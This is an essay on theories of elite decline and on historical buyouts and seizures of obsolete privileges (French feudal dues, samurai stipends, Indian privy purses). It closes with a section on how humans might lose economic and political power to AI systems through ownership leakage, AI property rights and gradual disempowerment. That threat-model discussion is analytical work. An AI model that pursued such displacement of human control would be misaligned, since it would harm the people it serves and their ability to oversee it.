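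The Italian political scientist Gaetano Mosca put less weight on character. In *The Ruling Class* (1896), he argued that ruling classes decline when they can no longer provide the services that brought them to power, or when those services become less important. A new source of wealth, a new religion or a new kind of useful knowledge gives other people abilities that society needs. The old class tries to keep its posts in the family, while the newcomers try to win those posts.

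One of Mosca's examples was the Venetian nobility, which he thought declined once its members stopped commanding galleys and trading overseas. But the nobles kept governing Venice until Napoleon's army arrived in 1797, long after many of them had moved their money into land. Mosca's theory sets no limit on how long a class can decline before it falls.

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter developed a fuller version in his 1927 essay on social classes, which appears in French in *Sociologie des impérialismes* (2013). He held that a class rises or falls according to how important its function is and how well its members perform it. He considered a function more important if it involved leading other people, and if the individuals who performed it were hard to replace. He thought a medieval warrior was harder to replace than a peasant, and an industrialist harder than a worker.

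In Schumpeter's account, the knights' decline began when nobles had fewer occasions to fight for their own interests. War stopped shaping their daily lives, they took up other occupations, and they came to see a summons from the prince as a chore. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, princes who wanted money reminded noble assemblies of their duty to serve, and nobles often preferred to pay. The princes hired mercenaries, and once those armies worked, the princes had no military reason to call out the nobles. Schumpeter thought gunpowder was mostly not to blame, because nothing prevented nobles from learning to use guns and cannon as they had once learned to fight on horseback.

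On this account, the nobles helped pay for their own substitutes, and those substitutes appeared partly because the nobles had already lost interest in the work. This complicates the leverage mechanism, in which a class weakens because others can do without it.

Schumpeter thought that a class that loses its function declines only if its members fail to move to another of equal importance. A class at the top has an advantage in making this move, since its prestige lasts for a while and the habit of command is useful in many jobs. European nobles moved into royal administration and the management of their estates. This slowed their decline but did not restore their independence, because they now exercised the king's authority instead of their own. Schumpeter noted that many of the best chairmen of British railway companies still came from the high nobility. The Qing bannermen had no such opening,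 since the law barred them from most other work.

He also admitted that rank changes more slowly than usefulness, and that people often value a job because of who does it. This is probably true, but it makes his theory harder to use, because the importance of a function cannot fully explain rank if high rank makes the function seem important.

### Pareto's two ways to fail

Pareto imagined grading everyone from 0 to 10 for ability in their own line of work, whether law, chess or theft. The people with the highest grades are the elite, and some of them govern. *The circulation of the élites* (2025), an exposition that quotes Pareto's treatise on sociology at length, explains that parents help their children into the governing elite whatever their ability, so weak people accumulate inside it and able people outside.

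Suppose a country of a million people has 10,000 places in its elite, filled by the 10,000 ablest people. If the elite then admits only its own children, and ability is not inherited at all, about 100 of the next generation's 10,000 ablest people will be in the elite and the other 9,900 will be outside it. Ability and education do run in families, so the real change would be slower, but in the same direction.

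The second way an elite can fail, according to Pareto, is by running short of people willing to use force. He distinguished people who live by their wits, Machiavelli's "foxes", from the "lions", who are loyal to tradition and ready to fight. Lions win power in a war or revolution. In the peace that follows, bargaining and finance bring better rewards than fighting, so foxes replace them. The subject class loses its cleverest members to the elite but keeps its fighters. Eventually the rulers are cunning but have few fighters, and their subjects need only a leader to overthrow them. Pareto thought that dissatisfied members of the elite usually supplied one.

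In the first account, the elite falls because it shuts talented people out, but in the second it can fall after letting the cleverest ones in. According to P2P Foundation's *Pareto's Theory on Cycles of Elite Succession*, Pareto's rulers try to survive by becoming more cunning and by admitting ambitious people from below. That should fix the problem of exclusion, but it may make the second problem worse. Pareto answered that a stable elite needs some lions as well as foxes, though he gave no way to work out how many.

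Neither account requires the elite to do anything for anyone. The idle lord with fifty armed men in his tower would be safe as long as he was willing to use them, but Pareto expected a long peace to make the lord's grandson reluctant to do so.

### Too many claimants for too few posts

In *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991), the American sociologist Jack Goldstone argued that elites could have almost the opposite problem, too many members who want something to do. Peter Turchin, a population biologist who turned to history, developed this idea into what he calls structural-demographic theory.

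The process starts when population grows faster than the economy. Wages fall and land becomes more expensive, so employers and landowners get richer. More families can afford an elite education and expect the positions that go with it. But the number of posts in government, the army and the church grows slowly. Disappointed candidates form rival factions, and some look for support among the poor. Meanwhile, prices rise faster than the state's revenue, and the rich resist new taxes.

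Goldstone applied this to England, whose population grew from a little over two million in 1500 to about five million just before the civil war of the 1640s. He used university enrolment as one sign of competition for elite positions. A famous individual example is Hong Xiuquan, who failed China's civil service examinations four times before leading the Taiping rebels.

Turchin's political stress index multiplies three terms:

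PSI = MMP × EMP × SFD

The first is mass mobilisation potential, or how ready ordinary people are to join a revolt:

MMP = (1/w) × u × y

Here w is the typical worker's wage divided by GDP per head, u is the share of the population living in towns, and y is the share aged 20 to 29. The second term is elite mobilisation potential:

EMP = (1/ε) × (E/S)

In this term, ε is average elite income divided by GDP per head, E is the number of people in the elite or competing to join it, and S is the number of posts. The last term, state fiscal distress, combines debt with distrust:

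SFD = (Y/G) × (1 − T)

Y is government debt, G is GDP, and T is the share of people who trust the government.

A made-up country shows how the terms combine:

| Quantity | At the start | Forty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Relative wage (w) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Share in towns (u) | 20% | 24% |
| Share aged 20 to 29 (y) | 15% | 16% |
| MMP | 0.03 | 0.048 |
| Relative elite income (ε) | 10 | 8 |
| Claimants per post (E/S) | 2 | 4 |
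| EMP | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Debt as a share of GDP (Y/G) | 50% | 75% |
| Trust (T) | 60% | 50% |
| SFD | 0.2 | 0.375 |
| PSI | 0.0012 | 0.009 |

The index rises 7.5 times, although no single term rises more than 2.5 times, because the terms are multiplied together. A steep rise in the index before a revolution can therefore come from much smaller rises in its terms. The value 0.009 is meaningful only in comparison with the same country's index at another time, and the formula doesn't specify the level at which a revolt should begin.

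The index also counts every post, whether or not its holder does useful work. If the country doubles the number of posts by creating sinecures, claimants per post fall from 4 to 2 and the index halves. The new salaries would have to double the debt, to 150 per cent of GDP, to cancel that fall. Taine thought the French court's useless offices would turn taxpayers against it, but in Turchin's formula such offices lower the index by giving ambitious nobles posts, until the debt from their salaries offsets the effect.

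So the theory predicts danger from competition for posts, not from idleness itself. A thousand law graduates without positions add far more to that competition than a thousand contented pensioners. A state could make things worse if it taught its idle nobles to want work but didn't find them any.

### Did anyone measure the decay before the fall?

All of these theories are easy to fit to a fall after it has happened. A historian who knows that a dynasty fell can nearly always find luxury at its court, and luxury is usually greatest when the dynasty is most powerful. Pareto's followers explain the defeat of Athens by an excess of foxes and the later decline of Sparta by a shortage of them. Welty's *Pareto's theory of elites* (2016) asks in its subtitle whether the theory is one of circulation or circularity.

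Sparta does offer one sign of decay that doesn't depend on hindsight. Herodotus gave it about 8,000 male citizens in 480 BC, and modern estimates for the time of its defeat at Leuctra in 371 BC are mostly between 1,000 and 1,500. Outsiders could rarely become citizens, and a citizen who could not pay for his share of the common meals lost his rights. The citizen body was therefore shrinking well before the defeat, roughly as Pareto's account of closed elites would predict. But these figures don't measure the quality of the citizens. Sparta's problem was also having too few members of the elite, whereas Turchin's theory concerns having too many.

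The loss of will to use force is harder to observe. In July 1789 Louis XVI gathered troops around Paris and then withdrew them. His commanders doubted that the soldiers would obey, so the withdrawal is not clear evidence that he lacked the will. Nicholas II was willing to use force in February 1917, when he ordered the Petrograd garrison to suppress the demonstrations. Soldiers fired on the crowds, and the next day many of them mutinied. A fair test would need evidence of what rulers were prepared to do when they still believed their troops were loyal.

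Schumpeter saw the danger of circular reasoning and insisted that a class's aptitude differs from its success. He wrote that the Goths who fought under King Teia in the sixth century were fit to be a warrior ruling class, even though they lost to the Byzantine general Narses. The distinction is right, but he gave historians no way to measure aptitude in other cases.

In *Persistence Through Revolutions* (2020), Alesina and colleagues studied the grandchildren of China's pre-revolutionary elite, whose families had lost their land and often their access to schooling under Mao. The grandchildren earned about 16 per cent more than people from other families. This would be surprising if the old landowners had lost power because they had become incapable. However, surviving family connections might explain part of the difference, and being good at earning money is not the same as being good at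 ruling.

The newest applications of Pareto's model have the same problem. Jacobin's *Vilfredo Pareto’s Sociology of a Ruling Class in Decline* (2026) finds that the present-day United States fits the model disturbingly well. It may, but nepotism, inherited advantage and expensive schooling are common both in elites that last and in elites that fall.

### Do dynasties have a natural lifespan?

Ibn Khaldun's theory of decline over forty-year generations is at least testable. If ruling groups wear out, an old regime should be more likely to collapse in any given year than a young one.

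Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) found no natural lifespan among 41 ancient empires. They lasted about 220 years on average, and their lifetimes fitted an exponential distribution, in which the yearly risk of collapse is the same at every age. With that average, about 42 per cent of empires would fall within Ibn Khaldun's 120 years by chance. A historian who studied only those could easily conclude that empires have a natural lifespan.

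A modest effect of age could have gone unnoticed in only 41 cases. Scheffer and colleagues studied hundreds of pre-modern states in *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (2023) and found that the risk of ending rose steeply for roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. This pattern fits theories of decay better, although it doesn't support a fixed span of three or four generations. It also does little to show which theory is right, because damage to farmland or growing inequality could make a state fragile with age even if its rulers stayed as tough as their ancestors. Luke Kemp, one of Scheffer's co-authors, argued in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that elites weaken their societies by extracting more and more from them, until a war, drought or epidemic causes collapse. Softness among elites plays little part in his explanation.

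States and their privileged classes also don't always fall together. A conquest can end a state but leave its landlords in place, and a ruling class can disappear while the state continues under the same name.

### Turchin's forecast and his critics

Turchin is one of the few theorists of decline to have made a prediction. In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, he warned that political instability in the United States and western Europe could peak around 2020, citing stagnant wages, a surplus of people with advanced degrees, and public debt. In 2020 he and Andrey Korotayev reported that anti-government demonstrations and riots had become more common.

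He deserves credit for that, but in the letter he also cited peaks of American unrest around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so anyone who extended the fifty-year rhythm would have predicted unrest around 2020 without counting graduates. Protest also increased in much of the world during the 2010s, including in countries with very different elites. A more demanding test would rank many countries by the index in one year and check whether the highest-ranked ones had more unrest over the next ten years.

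The data are weakest for the elite term. Governments don't count the people who want to join the elite, so Turchin has used substitutes such as the number of lawyers and the cost of tuition at Yale. Both are reasonable, but more lawyers might just mean more legal work. A researcher who knows when the unrest occurred can also, without any dishonesty, choose the substitutes that match its timing.

Critics have found a more serious problem in Seshat, the historical database that Turchin helped to found. In 2019 he and his colleagues used it in *Nature* to argue that belief in moralising gods appeared only after societies had become large and complex. Beheim and colleagues showed in 2021 that the analysis had counted missing values, about 60 per cent of the data on that belief, as evidence that the belief was absent. When they treated those values as unknown, the result no longer held, and Turchin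 and his colleagues retracted the paper. This error about religion does not refute the theory of elite overproduction. But records of disappointed office-seekers are at least as patchy as records of religion, and a historian who finds no trace of them in a peaceful century must also decide whether to count them as absent or unknown.

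## When are obsolete privileges bought out, and when are they seized?

Few privileged classes, even in decline, gave up their income voluntarily. Somebody else had to end the privilege, either by redemption, which pays the holder a capital sum, or by expropriation, which pays nothing. Many governments took a middle course, promising the full price and then paying only part of it or leaving other people to pay.

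### The price of 10 livres a year

Suppose a peasant owes his seigneur 10 livres a year for ever. A common way to price such an income is "20 years' purchase", which lets the peasant end the due by paying 20 times the yearly amount, or 200 livres. The seigneur loses nothing if he can lend that money at 5 per cent, because it then earns him the same 10 livres a year.

But a price that is fair to the seigneur gives the peasant little reason to pay beyond gaining his independence. If he has savings, he gives up 10 livres of interest to escape 10 livres of dues. If he has none, he has to borrow, and a village moneylender may well charge him more than 5 per cent.

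His decision depends even more on what he expects the government to do. Suppose he sees a one-in-ten chance each year, starting before the next payment, that the government will abolish the due without compensation. At 5 per cent interest, the payments he can expect to make are then worth only 60 livres today, and he would be foolish to pay 200. A buyout at full price works only if the people paying for it don't expect better terms later.

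### France, 1789–93

In August 1789, after peasants had burned châteaux across several provinces, the National Assembly declared the feudal regime entirely destroyed, but the same article made many feudal dues redeemable. Clère explains that many deputies regarded the dues as property, which the nation could take only if it paid for them.

The law of March 1790 therefore sorted the dues by their supposed origin. According to the theory behind the law, as described in *The Fall of Feudalism in France* (Herbert, 1921), some dues came from a lord's power over people and had become useless and unjust once he stopped protecting them. The Assembly abolished these without payment, including the remains of serfdom, the monopolies of mills and ovens, and the guard due that Burgundian villagers had fought in court. Other dues supposedly began as the price of a grant of land, and these stayed in force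 until somebody bought them out.

So the deputies accepted that a lord who no longer protected anyone should lose the payments for protection. But they treated the most profitable dues, such as shares of the harvest and fees on land sales, as payment for land, so it didn't matter what the lord now did. Herbert thinks this distinction was bad history, since both kinds of due went back to serfdom. It was also hard to challenge, because a peasant who denied that his holding had begun as a grant had to prove it, and the lord usually had the documents.

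Article 21 of a further decree, in May 1790, set the price at 20 times the yearly value for dues in money or labour and 25 times for dues in grain, poultry and other produce, according to the parliamentary record that Persée reproduces. A grain due worth 10 livres a year therefore cost 250 livres to redeem. The conditions made redemption harder still. A peasant who wanted to end his yearly dues also had to buy out the occasional ones, such as the fee on a sale he might never make. He had to settle his arrears first, and if he and his neighbours owed a due jointly, they had to redeem it together.

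Clère estimates that redeeming its dues could easily cost a village 50,000 or 60,000 livres, more than twenty years' worth of its direct taxes. He finds that the number of redemptions was insignificant outside a few departments. Most peasants also stopped paying the dues themselves. In the village of La Cropte, a crowd had already forced the crier sent to announce the dues to declare instead that the first man to pay would hang. In July 1790, just before the harvest, the commune of Nully sent a drummer round to forbid anyone to pay. The new courts, whose judges were elected, still ruled for the lords but could not make whole villages pay.

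France went to war in April 1792, and many peasants believed that a foreign victory would restore the payments they had stopped making. That June the legislators cancelled the fees on sales unless the lord could produce the original grant of land. In August they applied the same test to the yearly dues, and few lords could meet it. On 17 July 1793 the Convention, the assembly that now governed France, abolished all the remaining dues without compensating the lords. It spared only ordinary land rents and ordered the public burning of the lords' papers. Clère has no doubt that the Convention wanted the peasants' support for the war.

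The peasants were right to wait, because a man who paid 200 livres in 1790 to end his feudal dues avoided only three or four annual payments of 10 livres before his neighbours' dues were abolished for free.

Savoy, just across the border, had managed redemption better. Its ruler, the king of Sardinia, let communities buy out their dues from 1771, and Clère notes that French deputies favoured this approach in 1789. But Savoyard communities negotiated collectively, royal commissioners could settle price disputes, and nobody had reason to expect abolition without compensation. Herbert reports that the French Assembly considered leaving redemption to village communities but rejected the idea. Many Savoyard lords had received their money by the time French troops arrived in 1792. A revolutionary assembly then abolished the remaining dues without compensation, including those of the lords who had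 held out longest for a better price.

### Scotland, the slave colonies and Russia

In 1747 the British Parliament abolished the private courts that many Scottish lords and clan chiefs inherited. The courts still had a function, because they helped chiefs command their tenants. Some chiefs had just led theirs in a rebellion against the king. Owners of the courts claimed nearly £600,000 in compensation and received about £152,000 from the Treasury. The Duke of Argyll, who had supported the government, got £21,000, while chiefs who had joined the rebellion forfeited their estates.

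Britain's largest buyout, in 1833, had even less to do with idleness. Parliament voted £20 million, about 40 per cent of a year's government spending, to compensate the owners of some 800,000 enslaved people for a little under half of their official valuation. The owners had allies in Parliament and controlled colonial assemblies whose cooperation the government wanted. The government could also borrow most of the money, and British taxpayers finished repaying the debt only in 2015. The enslaved people received nothing, and the Act required most of them to keep working for their former owners without pay for up to six years, although this ended early, in 1838.

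American slave owners did much worse. In 1862 Abraham Lincoln offered federal money to the slave states that had stayed in the Union if they would abolish slavery, and their representatives turned it down. Three years later, after the Confederacy had lost the Civil War, the Thirteenth Amendment freed the remaining slaves without compensating their owners.

Russia's reform of 1861 made former serfs compensate their landowners. Officials capitalised a peasant's yearly dues at 6 per cent, so dues of 6 roubles became a price of 100. The state gave the landowner up to 80 roubles, mostly in bonds, and the peasant was supposed to pay him the other 20 directly. The peasant then owed the state 4.80 roubles a year for 49 years, or 235.20 in all. Because the old dues had also reflected what a serf could earn from his labour, the price was well above the market value of the land in regions with poor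 soil. Peasants there were in effect buying their freedom, although the law said they were paying only for land.

The nobles received most of the official price, but nearly half of what the state paid out in the first ten years went to clear their existing debts. The peasants fell behind on their payments. During the revolution of 1905, the government promised to halve the payments for 1906 and cancel them from 1907. The nobles had received their bonds long before, so the state bore the loss. In parts of Prussia, peasants had paid in land, giving up a third of their holdings if their tenure was hereditary and half if it was not (Nakamura 1985, *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (1)*). They needed no savings or credit to pay this way, but many were left with too little land to live on.

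### Japan's samurai

Samurai were hereditary warriors who, with their families, made up 5 or 6 per cent of Japan's population. Most lived on rice stipends from their lords. The new government that overthrew the shogun, Japan's military ruler, in 1868 ended the stipends in stages over less than nine years. How it treated a samurai depended heavily on which side he had taken and when.

Nakamura's *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)* traces how the shogun's own retainers lost their incomes. About 340 high-ranking retainers joined the new government early. They kept their tax income until January 1870, when the government cut it by 85 per cent on average. For retainers who submitted only after the decisive battle in the capital, the cuts reached 97 per cent on the largest incomes. Those who followed the shogun's family to a smaller domain fared even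 worse. Overall, the shogun's retainers had lost about 82 per cent of their stipends before the government offered them bonds.

The lords of the domains did much better because, unlike most of their retainers, they had something to trade. When they handed over their territories in 1869, the government let each keep a tenth of his domain's revenue as personal income. Many had been living on less than that because their domains were in debt, so their incomes went up.

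In 1873 the government introduced conscription, which gave it soldiers from every class. It no longer had a military reason to pay most samurai their stipends. In its official reasoning for ending them, the government put their cost at about a third of its revenue. Samurai Archives, a wiki, cites the historian Andrew Gordon for a figure of up to half around 1873. The two figures may be for different years, since the government cut spending on stipends in between.

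Japan's government first tried a voluntary buyout. From December 1873, holders of small hereditary stipends could exchange them for six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds, according to the National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend (100Yen)*. Officials hoped samurai would buy land or start businesses. Sakeda and Akita report in *The Samurai Disestablished* that 94,656 accepted. But many spent the money on living costs, and the government stopped the scheme in July 1875.

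A few samurai wanted to give up their stipends. Abei Iwane, a former domain official who received one himself, told his governor in 1874 that anyone who drew an unearned income for a day deprived a fellow citizen of a day's labour. Tawney later made the same argument against idle property owners. The governor had been obstructing samurai who tried to give up their stipends, probably because he feared they would end up destitute. Sakeda and Akita call Abei unusual, and he still believed that samurai should lead the other classes.

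In August 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory. It argued that the relation of lord and retainer had ended in 1867, so there had been no grounds for the stipends since then. It gave larger multiples to people with smaller stipends:

| Yearly stipend | Bond, in years of stipend | Interest on bond | Recipients | Interest as share of former income after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen or more | 5 to 7.5 | 5% | 519 | 34–44% |
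| 100 to 1,000 yen | 7.75 to 11 | 6% | 15,377 | 46–74% |
| 10 to 100 yen | 11.5 to 14 | 7% | 262,317 | 88–98% |
| Stipends that holders could already sell | 10 | 10% | 35,304 | 100% before tax |

In 1876, a samurai with a stipend of 30 yen a year could receive a bond for at most 420 yen, 14 times his stipend, under the ordinary terms. The bond paid 29.40 yen a year, so he lost almost no income in the exchange, but earlier cuts had already made his stipend tiny. His interest came to about 8 sen a day (100 sen made a yen), when a labourer earned 24. A great lord lost more than half his income but could still live very well on the rest.

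Nakamura compares the stipends, worth 34.6 million yen a year in 1869, with the interest that the bonds and earlier buyouts yielded ten years later. The interest came to 14.5 million yen, or 42 per cent as much, and rising prices had reduced that to perhaps 35 per cent. He concludes that the government had in effect cancelled more than 60 per cent of the stipends, although on paper it had paid compensation.

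The Meiji government had very little cash to offer the samurai for their privileges. Officials had hoped in 1872 to borrow 30 million yen abroad, but they eventually raised 10 million in London. The government therefore paid the samurai in bonds, which meant they had to lend it the money for their own compensation. The bonds of 1876 had a face value of 174.6 million yen, nearly three times the yearly budget.

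The largest of several samurai revolts broke out in Satsuma, in the south-west, early in 1877. According to Samurai Archives, many scholars consider the loss of stipends a main cause, but Nakamura's figures complicate that explanation. Kagoshima, the prefecture that included Satsuma, received 92 per cent of the special 10 per cent bonds, the most generous in the table. Satsuma's leader, Saigo Takamori, enthusiastically supported a plan in 1872 to cut stipends by about a third and then buy out the rest. He left the government in 1873 after losing a dispute over whether to invade Korea.

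Many rebels had also lost their rank, their monopoly of military service and their right to wear swords, and the bonds did not compensate them for these losses. Samurai in Satsuma were unusually numerous and well armed, which helps to explain both their good terms and their revolt. The government's largely conscript army defeated the rebels by September, so samurai were probably no longer indispensable as soldiers.

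### The Indian princes

When British rule in India ended in 1947, more than 500 princes still governed their own territories. The new Indian government persuaded almost all of them to give these up, sometimes by putting heavy pressure on them. In return, it promised the more important rulers tax-free yearly payments called privy purses, and wrote the promise into the constitution.

On 28 December 1971 the president approved an amendment that ended official recognition of the princes, abolished the purses and extinguished "all rights, liabilities and obligations" connected with them, as the Gazette of India (1971) records. The princes got no compensation. The official statement of reasons, attached to *The Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* (1971), described the purses and privileges as "unrelated to any current functions and social purposes" and incompatible with an egalitarian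 society.

Few governments have stated the argument from lost function so plainly. But it fits the purses badly, because the princes received them for giving up their function, so the payments were never related to a current one. A government that buys a house in instalments can't stop paying because the seller no longer lives there. Critics of the princes could object that much of what they sold had never rightfully been theirs. But that was a reason to refuse the bargain in 1949, not to stop paying after India had taken the territory.

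Members of the upper house discussed the broken promise openly on 9 December. The Rajya Sabha's *The Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Bill, 1971* (1971) records the debate. A. P. Jain, a member of the ruling party, said India had offered the rulers concessions to persuade them to join India during the crisis after partition, when some were delaying or negotiating with Pakistan's leader. Those provisions, he said, had "now become irrelevant". T. Chengalvaroyan made the argument in legal terms, citing a doctrine that a treaty binds only while the circumstances that produced it last. He was answering critics of the bill, who warned that a state which repudiated this covenant might repudiate its loans and pensions next.

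Prime Minister Indira Gandhi first tried to abolish the purses in 1970, but the upper house narrowly rejected her bill and the Supreme Court overturned an order derecognising the princes. She then won a large majority in the election of March 1971. The war with Pakistan began only six days before the debate, so it did not cause a decision she had already made by 1970, although she told the house that soldiers were fighting as equals, a prince among them. Saving money was not the main motive either, since the purses cost about 48 million rupees a year by 1970, far less than 1 per cent of the central government's revenue. Jain thought the princes would have got a better deal if they had agreed terms earlier.

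### Leverage, credit, payers and war

The last column of this table is only a rough guide, because it compares payments variously with claims, official prices and past incomes.

| Holders | Who was supposed to pay | What the holders could still do | What they received |
|---|---|---|---|
| French lords, 1790–93 | Peasants | Win in court, but not collect | Almost nothing for redeemable dues |
| Scottish lords, 1747 | Taxpayers | Help the government control the Highlands | About a quarter of their claims |
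| British slave owners, 1833 | Taxpayers | Obstruct the law in Parliament and the colonies | Just under half the valuation |
| Russian nobles, 1861 | Former serfs, through the state | Obstruct reform in the provinces | 80 to 100% of the price, before debts |
| Samurai, 1869–76 | Taxpayers, mainly farmers | Rebel, with shrinking chances | About 40% of their former income |
| Indian princes, 1949–71 | Taxpayers | Go to court, until the constitution changed | 22 years of payments |

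How much leverage the holders still had explains much of the difference in price. Russia's rulers still relied on nobles to run the countryside, and its nobles did best. The contrasts between loyal and rebel Scots and between the shogun's early and late defectors also support this explanation. They are better evidence because the government and the kind of privilege were the same within each pair.

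It also matters whether the payers can refuse. French peasants had to pay the compensation themselves, and they could refuse by keeping their harvest. British taxpayers who objected to compensating slave owners couldn't withhold that money, because it wasn't billed separately. Russia's peasants were billed separately, but by a state with a loyal army. When the state advances the money, the holders of the privilege are paid even if the payers later default.

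A state can buy out privileges only if people will lend to it or accept its bonds. Revolutionary France was nearly bankrupt, though it agreed to buy out some tithes that laymen owned. In 1792 a deputy named Dorliac proposed that the nation buy out the fees on land sales in the same way, but hardly anyone supported him. Japan paid in bonds it could not immediately redeem, so poor credit does not always lead to seizure.

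War can make privilege holders' claims worthless within months, but mainly when the holders are on the losing side or the government badly needs the people who pay them. American slave owners and the shogun's retainers lost civil wars, and French legislators needed peasants to fight. Russia's defeat in the Crimea helped to end serfdom, but the nobles received compensation because the tsar still needed them.

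### Does a promise outlast the reason for making it?

India's princes gave up their states at once in return for payments over a lifetime, and then depended on the goodwill of governments that had no further use for them. Even so, they did not do badly. At 5 per cent interest, the 22 yearly payments they received were worth about 66 per cent as much as the same income paid for ever. A lump sum in 1949 would have been safer, but a new and poor country might not have agreed to one.

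A government has more reason to keep a promise if breaking it would hurt someone it still needs. Lenders have this protection because the state will want to borrow from them again. Critics of India's bill in effect claimed the same protection for the princes' purses when they warned about loans and pensions. The warning failed, probably because investors could easily tell a purse from a government bond.

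Japan's government removed that difference by letting banks use the samurai's bonds as backing for their notes, partly to keep up the bonds' price. By Nakamura's figures, the banks deposited 27 per cent of the bonds. Merchants and moneylenders ran many of these banks, so a default would have ruined people the government needed for industrial growth, as well as the former warriors it no longer needed. The bonds still did not guarantee anyone a living, because inflation after the Satsuma rebellion reduced their value even though the government kept paying the promised interest.

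## Why might humans living off AI-run production resemble a functionless aristocracy?

India's princes and Japan's samurai ended up living on payments from governments that no longer needed them. Several writers on AI think most or all humans could end up in a similar position in an economy with AI-run production, where AI systems and machines do nearly all productive work, including management. Few people could then live on wages, so the rest would depend on returns from capital, such as dividends and rent, or on transfers from the state.

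Someone living on dividends would resemble a landlord, while someone living on transfers would be more like a Manchu bannerman drawing a stipend. Most people own too little to live on dividends. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Of the publicly traded shares that American households hold, the richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent and the poorer half own 1 per cent.

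### Landowners in the Industrial Revolution

The AI researcher Beren Millidge compared humanity to an aristocracy in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). He was answering people who expect humans to stay in charge of an AI economy because they will own its capital. Before the Industrial Revolution, he wrote, landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics. The huge investments then needed for factories, canals and railways should have put them in a perfect position to keep their power. But within one or two centuries they were minor players at best.

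Millidge gives five reasons for the resemblance. One is that owners can end up holding the wrong assets when the form of capital changes. Industrialists who started with little overtook landowners because factories were so much more profitable than farmland, and today's owners could likewise be overtaken. They can't protect themselves by buying a share of everything, because much of the growth happens in new firms that outsiders cannot invest in.

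His third reason is that owners rarely capture all the value their capital helps to create. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could set a rent that took nearly all the surplus. He did not know what a factory on the same site would earn, so the industrialist kept the surplus beyond the rent. Industrialists could also bargain well because there were many landowners and few people who could run a factory. Fourth, even small losses like these add up over time. Finally, managers usually know far more about a business than its shareholders do. AI managers would also think faster than human shareholders, so humans might lose control of their companies long before they lost ownership.

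England fits Millidge's dates better than some of his reasons. Landowners dominated county government until 1888, and Schumpeter thought nobles made some of the best railway chairmen, so the new economy did not shut them out. But while nobles could learn to run a railway as well as anyone else, humans might not be able to keep up with AI managers.

### A leak of 1 per cent

Millidge's point about small losses is easy to work out. Suppose humans start out owning everything and keep 99 per cent of their share in each round of investment, while AIs get the rest. After n rounds the human share is 0.99ⁿ, so it reaches one half when

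n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69

After about 229 rounds, humans have a tenth left. Millidge thinks established owners actually keep less than half of the value in each round. Even if they kept exactly half, they would have less than 1 per cent left after seven rounds.

He does not say how long a round lasts, except that faster growth makes it shorter. The result also depends heavily on what the 1 per cent is taken from. Suppose humans keep everything they already own and lose only 1 per cent of each round's growth. If the economy grows by 10 per cent a round, their capital grows by 9.9 per cent, and their share takes about 762 rounds to halve instead of 69.

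The calculation also leaves out differences in saving. Suppose capital earns 10 per cent a year, humans spend 30 per cent of that income and AIs reinvest all of theirs. If 1 per cent of human wealth leaked to AIs just once, AIs would own as much as humans after about 166 years. If AIs spent more of their income than humans did, the human share could recover.

The sum's most important assumption is that AIs can own property. If the law doesn't allow it, whatever one human owner loses must go to another human, a company or a state. Some legal scholars want to change the law. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts and hold property, as corporations can, because they think this would make a catastrophic conflict with humans less likely.

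*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes companies run by AIs, called A-corps, and concedes that successful ones would accumulate resources. It responds to the worry about human disempowerment by arguing that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and that under present law they will probably go to a few AI companies. Humans could still vote, regulate AI and redistribute the money. But AIs that own property might also get the vote. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots join the workforce as legal persons, become the main producers and consumers, and eventually outnumber human voters.

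### Institutions that no longer need people

Humans could lose influence even if AIs never owned anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. According to the paper, this second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

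In the United States, wages make up about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If AI replaced most workers, people would lose their wages and, unless someone supported them, their influence as customers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. It would also have less to fear from its own forces if they were automated. The Petrograd garrison mutinied in 1917 after soldiers had fired on crowds, but automated forces might continue to obey orders to fire.

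Humans could lose their role in running firms and states without anyone planning it. A firm that insists on human managers loses business to competitors that use AI, and a state that relies on human soldiers and officials falls behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

Kulveit and his co-authors argue that taxing AI companies and giving people the money would move the problem to the state, which would gain economic leverage over its citizens just as it stopped needing their taxes. In Emerson's terms, citizens would depend heavily on a state that hardly depended on them.

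Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse*. They think governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. A government funded by oil gains little by building schools, and Drago and Laine expect revenue from AI to have the same effect. They also warn that a state that taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind states that did not.

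Their own examples show that the resource curse is not automatic. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers decide how much to spend on their people by judging what threatens their rule.

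If they are right, people in oil states get a share when they are dangerous to ignore, whether or not they are useful. Norway is a different kind of exception because it was already a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy when it found oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse, because AI could also replace the soldiers and officials oil states still need.

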